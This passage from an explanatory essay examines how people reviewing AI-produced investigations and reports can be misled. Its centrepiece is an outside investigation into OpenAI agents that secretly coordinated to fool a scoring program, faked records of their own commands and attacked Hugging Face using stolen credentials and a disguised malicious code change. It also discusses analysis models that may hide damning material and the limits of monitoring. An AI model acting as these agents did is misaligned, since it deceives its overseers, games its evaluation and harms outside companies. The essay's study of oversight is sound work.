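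A reviewer can become more accurate without getting any better at catching errors. The manager in the earlier example was right 80 percent of the time on her own and copied the report's conclusion 70 percent of the time. If her reports came from software that was right 95 percent of the time, her accuracy would rise to about 90 percent (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8), but she would still catch only 24 percent of the wrong reports. She would also be less accurate than the software alone, because she would reject some correct reports.

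Sánchez also describes a study that raises the concern that people who check AI output may lose skill over time. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After they had used AI routinely, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. This was a single before-and-after comparison, and other changes over the same period might explain the fall. If AI did cause it, staff whom an organisation relies on to catch the software's mistakes could gradually become worse at catching them.

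## AI-written and AI-analysed investigations in practice

Experimenters plant the mistakes in their studies, so they can count how many the reviewers miss. In a real investigation nobody has a list of right answers, so it is hard to tell how far AI analysis has misled the people relying on it. In the summer of 2026, three researchers used AI agents to investigate other AI agents, and they described in detail the errors they caught and the ones they might have missed.

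### The attack and the investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they began working together to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

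OpenAI then let in three outside researchers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives their findings and a long account of how they reached them.

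### How three people handled 1,300 transcripts

The underlying record consisted mainly of a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts were as long as 10,000 novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need about nine years to finish them. Albergotti's estimate may be low, since it works out to fewer than eight novels, or roughly a million tokens, per transcript.

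The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, for most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of it, which OpenAI provided for free. In a typical analysis, copies of Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. They listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a document with conclusions and anecdotes.

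The investigators ran twelve of these searches over the full set of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to absorb in the time. The investigators did not manage to read and use much of the analysis from the searches on large joint projects and team structures.

Like the manager at the chemical plant, they had reports to judge and a record too long to read. Wijk and colleagues say that in practice they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

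The effort of checking was a good reason to defer to the agents. But the investigators thought the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", also pointed out in a post on X that a single agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

### Errors, slant and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons why this reliance was a weakness. The simplest is that the agents made mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Anyone could discover the second error by checking the transcripts, but a chart can look complete even when much of its data is missing.

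The searches missed things too. Some of the attacking agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. An early search for deception missed this. A later search, designed to find tampering, led the investigators to at least 96 transcripts with faked commands, but it missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

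Results could also depend heavily on the investigators' definition. One search found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of cheating, gave about 50 percent. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but readers would get very different impressions depending on which one they saw.

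The second concern was that the agents' accounts were slanted. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

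The second agent's review was *open verification*, a second check by someone who knows the first conclusion. It made the account less accurate, but anchoring is an unlikely explanation, because the second agent disagreed with the first. The two agents more probably made correlated errors, since both were reading a transcript full of the attacker's reasons for its actions, and both were presumably copies of the same model. A third copy might therefore have done no better. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

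Wijk and colleagues also suspected that their analysis agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. Readers therefore can't correct for the slant just by assuming everything was a little worse than the agents reported.

The last concern was that the analysis agents might have lied. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to examine what its own copies had done. They did not notice any lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have. Cotra says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that their method was "completely not robust" to a model that hid the most worrying material. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think the model would try to sabotage the investigation.

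Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had seen many of those errors. But nobody gave human researchers the same transcripts to analyse, and people also make mistakes when they read millions of words.

### What the investigators checked by hand

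Greenblatt says the team did their best to check the most important claims themselves. They asked the agents to set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. They also read many of the messages on the board and parts of many transcripts.

An analysis agent had usually picked out those parts. Reading them was a good way to test what the agent had said about them, but it could not reveal what it had passed over. The investigators also read some passages they had selected at random and some OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. For a number of the anecdotes in their report, they could not read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

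Some of the agents' work was much easier to test because correct answers were available. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, so the investigators and their agents built a program to estimate when each action took place. It relied on times an attacking agent had happened to see, for example in a reply from a website. To test the program, the investigators hid some known times from it and compared its estimates with the hidden times. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes.

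These tests mostly covered stretches of transcript with many known times. Where few times were known, the estimates could be off by hours, the worst by about nine. The investigators still knew roughly how far to trust the program, but they had no comparable way to measure whether an agent had summarised another agent's motives fairly.

### How the account changed on the third visit

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. Their understanding of the attack changed greatly as they received more of the record.

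| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of message board activity they covered | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown | Little with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | What kinds of messages the agents sent, but not how real their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | Which large projects the agents pursued, who led them and how they faked commands |

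The investigators learned how much they were missing by starting from the record rather than from agents' accounts of it. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then used a larger sample to reach the estimate of 30 percent. When the investigators repeated the test on their third visit, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the author of six more.

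Checking the second draft against the 285 transcripts would not have exposed the gap. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would tend to miss agents working on the other projects that the attack grew out of.

The new transcripts showed the investigators who had written and read each message, so they could follow a project from one agent to the next. They had already seen agents giving one another orders and vetoing plans, but Cotra says they had not known how much of this was real coordination and how much was "weird play-acting". They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", part of two agents' names, for a stage of a project. One of those agents, PHASEONE[big], turned out to have coordinated several of the largest projects. Greenblatt says the team did not properly understand many of these things until the final day.

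If the investigation had ended after two days, the published account would have contained much less. It would not necessarily have misled anyone, because the investigators said in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and warned in their second that they might be missing important events.

### Why they used AI anyway

Wijk and colleagues say that an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. The length of the transcripts makes this plausible. Without AI, three people could have read a small sample carefully and might have described a few attackers more accurately. But they could hardly have traced projects that involved hundreds of agents, or estimated how many agents had joined the attack.

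Some of the pressure to delegate came from the schedule OpenAI had set. With several months and a larger team, people could have checked far more of the analysis by hand, though they would still have needed AI to navigate the record. The investigators say they are less confident in their understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents that people can investigate manually.

Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse. He thinks AI agents are making oversight harder more quickly than better AI tools are making it easier. The agents in this case at least wrote their messages and reasoning in natural language, which future systems might not do.

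### OpenAI's terms, and what critics made of them

OpenAI limited the investigators to the part of the incident between June 26 and July 13 and to seven agreed questions, one of which it had asked them to add. The investigation did not cover how training had led to the agents' behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. These limits excluded much of what METR had recently asked for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to examine the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

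The investigators could not run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask for what they wanted.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also revised the report's facts, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

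OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Readers could easily assume that the investigators had checked them, because the account came out alongside an independent report.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He had in mind the days after July 13, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that trade secrets don't justify restricting access, because outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual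 property to protect. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites the short visits and the reliance on AI agents as reasons not to consider the investigation complete.

The investigators viewed their access much more favourably. They thanked OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and answering their questions, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But they acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They had worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

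The critics are right about the scope. However, OpenAI twice gave the investigators more data, and the data made the incident look more serious, which seems inconsistent with wanting only a flattering report. The footnote raises a subtler problem. Readers can't tell which passages the investigators softened and can't open the transcripts to find out, so they have to rely on the investigators, who had relied on the agents.

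thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has since agreed to further outside assessments, signing agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI will still choose which of its staff Apollo can interview.

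### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

The person who signs an AI-drafted police report was usually present at the events it describes, an advantage the METR and Redwood investigators lacked. Axon, a large American maker of body cameras, introduced one drafting program, Draft One, in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in the gaps the program leaves for required details, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate.

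A draft based on audio will leave out anything that nobody mentioned aloud, such as a gesture or a knife on a table, unless the officer adds it. The officer may remember the knife, but reading a fluent draft before writing anything down may also lead them to remember the event as the draft describes it. The anchoring experiments make this a reasonable worry, although they did not test it on police officers.

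Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as a statement in a draft from Heber City, Utah, that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, were more concerned about small errors. In 2024 they told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI, and gave the example of an otherwise good report that included an officer who had not been at the scene. The prosecutors expected officers to miss some such errors even though officers had to vouch for their reports.

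A supervisor reading the finished report may be unable to tell which sentences the software wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so once an officer had copied the text into the department's records system, nobody could compare the final report with the draft. A defence lawyer with the footage could still show that a sentence was false, but not whether the officer had written it or had failed to correct it. An officer under cross-examination could blame the software, and the court would have trouble checking whether that was true.

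California addressed this in Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. When police use AI to write all or part of an official report, the report must include a disclosure that names the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it used. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's own statement.

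These records make it possible to measure how much officers change the drafts. If an officer's last fifty reports were almost identical to their drafts, a supervisor would have reason to compare a few with the footage. The drafts might all have been accurate, so the lack of editing would not prove that the officer was careless. A saved draft also would not help anyone notice a knife that was missing from both the draft and the final report.

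### Fabricated references in a government report

Deloitte Australia's report for the country's employment department contained errors that an outsider could find without confidential records. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations, and published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by an academic whose work he knew, and the book did not exist. The report also cited other nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

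Before Rudge read the report, Deloitte had issued it under its own name and the department had accepted and published it. Either could have caught the false references by looking them up in a library catalogue or a legal database.

In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Both organisations said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

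That may be true, since a consultant can support a sound conclusion with a bad citation. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which he took to mean that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, while checking whether it supports the claim can take hours. If nobody had looked up these references, nobody can have checked whether they supported the report's claims.

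## How the way a report is produced changes the risk

The way a report is produced can change the reviewer's task. She may trust the text more or less depending on who she thinks wrote it, and different ways of working lead to different mistakes. To separate these effects, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only the name of its author. Some checks are equally easy either way, such as looking up a nonexistent book that a language model or a consultant invented.

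### The same advice under a different name

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, varied the stated source of diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight X-rays each, with advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays.

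The radiologists thought less of the advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses or those of the other physicians. Wrong advice led to many wrong diagnoses under either label. Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Some of them might have made the same mistakes without advice, which the study could not test because every participant received it. The study could also have missed a modest effect of the label, particularly among the other physicians (p = 0.08).

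Another X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found the opposite preference. Physicians rated advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test whether the label affects how many errors people accept.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) used longer texts. People edited research abstracts, and only some of the editors knew whether a person or an AI had written the original. Reviewers later accepted 77 percent of the AI-written abstracts whose editors had known the source and 71 percent of those whose editors had not, a difference that could be due to chance. For human-written abstracts, the two rates were almost identical.

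None of these experiments used an investigative report, so any claim that reviewers treat an AI-written investigation differently from an identically worded human-written one is largely an inference. There is better evidence about features that often differ between AI-written and human-written reports, though each of these also varies among human authors.

### The author's stake in the conclusion

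An author with a stake in a conclusion has a reason to stop looking once the evidence supports it. If the investigator at the chemical plant also supervised maintenance, he might not check the maintenance log, even if every sentence he writes is true. The company that built a language model or wrote its instructions may also want a particular answer, though the model itself has no job to protect.

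*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether two of the company's Claude models might carry out sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by other members of its staff and one by METR.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, the internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR expected its own assessment to depend on. Some concerned the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out reasoning about misbehaviour. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure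 on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR would probably not have found this mistake by comparing the draft with the documents it already had. The episode is good evidence that an outsider's questions can improve a report whose author has a stake in its conclusions. It is weaker evidence about how that stake affects the report, because an author with nothing to gain could have given the same hasty answer, and Anthropic's own staff found the mistake.

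METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models, which it could not directly verify. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it wrote the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, and changed nothing.

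An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier points, although some of the remaining issues were new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the report might be overconfident about how reliably Anthropic could detect misbehaviour. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it received answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

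Outsiders who run an investigation themselves have more say over what to look for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot investigation of this kind. The Decoder says the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the publication. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

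Outside investigators still depend on the company for evidence, and they have to negotiate for access, most of which the company's own staff already have. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's report, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days in OpenAI's offices.

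A developer-written report that outsiders have persistently questioned may therefore be better informed than a short independent investigation. Its main weakness is that the developer chose the argument and may have had reasons to leave some questions out.

### How much of the record the author used

Software can read more of the record than a person can. A program could have read both of the plant's logs in less time than the investigator needed to open one. But a person or program that reads the whole record can still write a report that distorts it.

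*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models changed the sentiment of news interviews and product reviews when summarising them. They did so in about 22 percent of cases. An AI summary could similarly turn a witness's mixed account of the operator into a critical one without stating anything false.

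The models in the main study were small or old, and included GPT-3.5. Alessa and colleagues also tested two newer models. Qwen3-4B changed the sentiment of 46 percent of the interviews, and Gemma 3 27B changed 42 percent. Both changed the sentiment of roughly 27 percent of the product reviews. Neither is among the strongest current models, so these results are weak evidence of what the best ones would do.

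Summaries also favoured the beginning of the source over the middle in about 6 percent of cases in the main study and in 13 to 24 percent with the two newer models. If the control log came before the maintenance log, a summary with this bias might give more space to the operator than to the alarm.

The paper's reviewers had reasonable objections to both measures. The sentiment labels came from another language model, which had to give each text a single label even if the sentiment was mixed. The measure of emphasis ignored the end of the source. The academic who oversaw the reviews added that a good summary should not treat all parts of an interview equally, because some matter more than others. The study shows that models can alter the framing of a text. It had no human participants, and it does not show that models do this more than human authors or that readers reach different conclusions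 as a result.

### Scattered and repeated errors

A program that writes every report may make the same mistake each time, whereas five investigators will make a variety of mistakes. Once a reviewer learns that the program overlooks maintenance logs, for example, she knows to check them for every report. Until then, the omission won't look odd to her, because all the reports share it.

A second model checking the first may miss such mistakes because it may make them too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

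Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, an organisation may therefore find it harder to get a usefully different second opinion. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it shared them.

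The earlier example had only two possible causes, so an investigator and a manager who were both wrong necessarily named the same one. Most accidents have many possible causes, so two people who made unrelated mistakes would usually name different ones, and their disagreement would alert somebody. Two models that share a misconception can name the same wrong cause, leaving no disagreement to alert anyone.

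Asking more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

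*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. If several equally accurate judges have the same correlation *r* between each pair, averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × r)

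For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make three people worth about 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because forecasters all miss the same surprises. If error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, two people who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from other research, not from people who answered these 568 questions.

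A second model may still find some of the first one's mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) suggests that two different models together may review papers better than either alone, even if one is poor at cross-checking numbers. It tested only two models, on papers from one venue. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the research it surveys on self-correction and self-preference had not compared review within the same conversation to review by a fresh copy of the model or by a different model. Most of the firm evidence on shared errors concerns short questions with known answers, so applying it to accounts of what caused an accident is an inference.

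### Numbers that come from the wrong place

Traceability helps a reviewer only if she finds the right evidence. The overflow report wrongly gave 02:47 as the time the inlet valve closed. If a different valve had closed at that time, a manager who searched the control log for "02:47" would have found that valve's entry and might have marked the claim as correct.

AI research agents often make this kind of mistake, according to Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*. They studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen research problems and submitted their working files. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. To find out what was wrong, the researchers traced 211 numerical results from a sample of the papers back to the files, and found proper support for 158.

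Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six were not in the files at all. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another attributed a baseline method's result to its new method. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers had the wrong source. Checking only whether a number appeared in the files would have missed 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones.

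Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks the context. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then compares the words that identify the entry with the words around the number in the paper:

score = shared words ÷ √(different words in the two contexts combined × words around the number)

The program then repeats this with up to ten slightly altered numbers. It certifies the original number only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than every altered one. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, so the program certified it. Another paper's result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

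The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them had the right source. It was much less useful for showing that a number was wrong, because it left about two-thirds of the traceable numbers uncertified. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the traceable numbers when given the same evidence as the annotators, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers with the wrong source.

The study did not include papers by human researchers, who also copy figures from the wrong row, and it did not test whether people catch more errors when a report has better links. A link could even make a reviewer less careful if she takes it as a sign that somebody has checked the claim.

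Many readers who wanted to reproduce AI-written research would lack the files to do so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83 percent of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### More text than anyone can check

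AI also makes it easy to produce more claims than a reviewer has time to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 14,577 numerical claims in 99 of the papers, or about 147 per paper. If each claim took three minutes to trace, one person would need more than seven hours for a single paper and about 18 working weeks for all 99. If seven of the 147 numbers in a paper were wrong, a reviewer who checked three at random would have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one error.

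Reviewers tend to check the most prominent numbers, which may not be representative. The benchmark's AI judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checking program certified 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63 percent of Sol's. Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results correctly and been less reliable about the rest, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. When they checked a few of the uncertified numbers by hand, some were correct.

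A long report can be as easy to check as a short one if its author separates the few claims that support the conclusion from the background. But if the author also decides which claims those are, the reviewer will again be checking what the author thought important.

### Polish as a sign of effort

Good presentation used to take an author time, so readers had some reason to treat it as a sign of care. With AI, it takes almost no time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people generally cannot tell AI-generated content from human work reliably better than chance, and that evaluators often rated AI-generated documents as better. Even before AI, applicants who could pay for professional editing had an advantage.

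Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested the effect of polish on 903 office workers. Its account of this in-house research is brief. Each participant read one version of a proposal to reduce IT support requests by building a self-help website. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits instead of the number of support requests.

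Participants who read a version polished by AI were 22 percent less likely to notice the missing plan and 15 percent less likely to notice the wrong measure than those who read the rough version. They were also 18 percent less willing to give feedback, and 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort. Because one of the flaws was an omission, the experiment is more relevant to the disabled alarm than most studies of AI advice are.

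Participants spent 62 percent longer reviewing the polished version and read it 31 percent more slowly. Atlassian's polishing had added formatting and replaced plain words with business language, so the text may have been harder to understand as well as more impressive. If both figures describe the same reading, the polished version was also about 12 percent longer (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12). The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of polish as a sign of effort from the possible effects of difficulty and length.

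Atlassian does not say what share of each group found the flaws, so a 22 percent reduction could mean a fall from 90 percent to 70 or from 10 percent to 8. A language model coded the participants' written answers. The polish had little effect on managers and people over 45, but comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than the main result.

A third version of the proposal was just as polished but was labeled "Early Draft" and included a request for feedback, which almost entirely removed the effect. Since the label and the request appeared together, either could have been responsible. The plant's investigator could label a draft this way, but not the final report that he wants the manager to sign.

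### One report or two opposed ones

An investigator's report usually argues for one conclusion. Researchers studying how people might supervise AI systems call this arrangement *consultancy*. They have compared it with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran an influential early test of AI debate. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the AI systems could read, and could rely on quotations that a program had verified. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after hearing from a single consultant, and 60 percent with no help. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 percent of the time.

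AI judges became more accurate when two opposing debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single consultant was. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a likely reason from earlier research, in which many human judges made mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to point that evidence out.

These experiments show how a one-sided report can mislead a reader, but they exaggerate how often an ordinary one would, because the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed them would be right 50 percent of the time, while a manager who always believed an investigator with a 95 percent success rate would be right 95 percent of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes that forcing a consultant to argue for false answers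 weakens consultancy as a comparison.

Later results have been less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments in which debate did not reliably help judges when the debaters had no private information. It also reports a new experiment with 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote from.

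Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent, still only 7.6 points above what guessing would give. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change. The low starting figures are not surprising, because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. People who read a debate also did somewhat better on related questions it had not covered, but that improvement could easily have been chance.

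Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. An organisation that uses a cheaper model to judge between two reports therefore cannot assume that debate will make the model more accurate.

A second report that blamed the alarm would give the manager the alternative explanation that the first one lacked. The experiments gave each side an answer to defend, and one of the two was always right. At the plant, though, somebody would first have to think of the alarm. A second author who argued only that the operator had been attentive would oppose the first report without finding what it had left out.

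The evidence for these features varies a good deal in strength, and little of it comes from people reviewing whole investigations:

| Feature of production | Expected effect on the review | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The report names an AI or a human author, with the same text | Ratings may change, but reviewers accept about as many errors | Moderate for diagnostic advice (Gaube and colleagues), inferred for reports |
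| The author has a stake in the conclusion | Awkward questions go unasked, and the reviewer may not think of them | Weak. METR shows that outside questions can help, not that the stake caused the problem |
| The author read more of the record | More reason to rely on the report, unless the author distorted the material | Weak. Alessa and colleagues measured changes in summaries, not in readers' judgments |
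| The same errors recur across reports or models | Agreement between models adds less than agreement between independent judges | Strong for short questions (Kim and colleagues), inferred for investigations |
| Claims are traceable to their source | Faster checks and fewer misattributed claims, if the reviewer confirms the source | Moderate for numbers in AI-written papers (Alfaqeeh and colleagues), inferred for reviewers |
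| The report is long, or there are many reports | The reviewer checks a smaller share of the claims | Follows from arithmetic, with little evidence on how reviewers respond |
| The text is highly polished | Reviewers notice fewer flaws and criticise less | Limited to one company experiment (Atlassian) |
| The reviewer sees one side instead of two | Misleading arguments are harder to resist | Moderate but mixed for questions with two answers (Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues), inferred for investigations |

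## Review procedures meant to reduce anchoring, and how well they work

The manager at the chemical plant cannot change how the investigator wrote the overflow report, but her employer can decide what she sees first, what she must write down before she signs, and whether anyone will find out if she misses something. Researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly on scans, fingerprints and short questions, so applying the results to whole reports is again partly inference.

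### Blind verification

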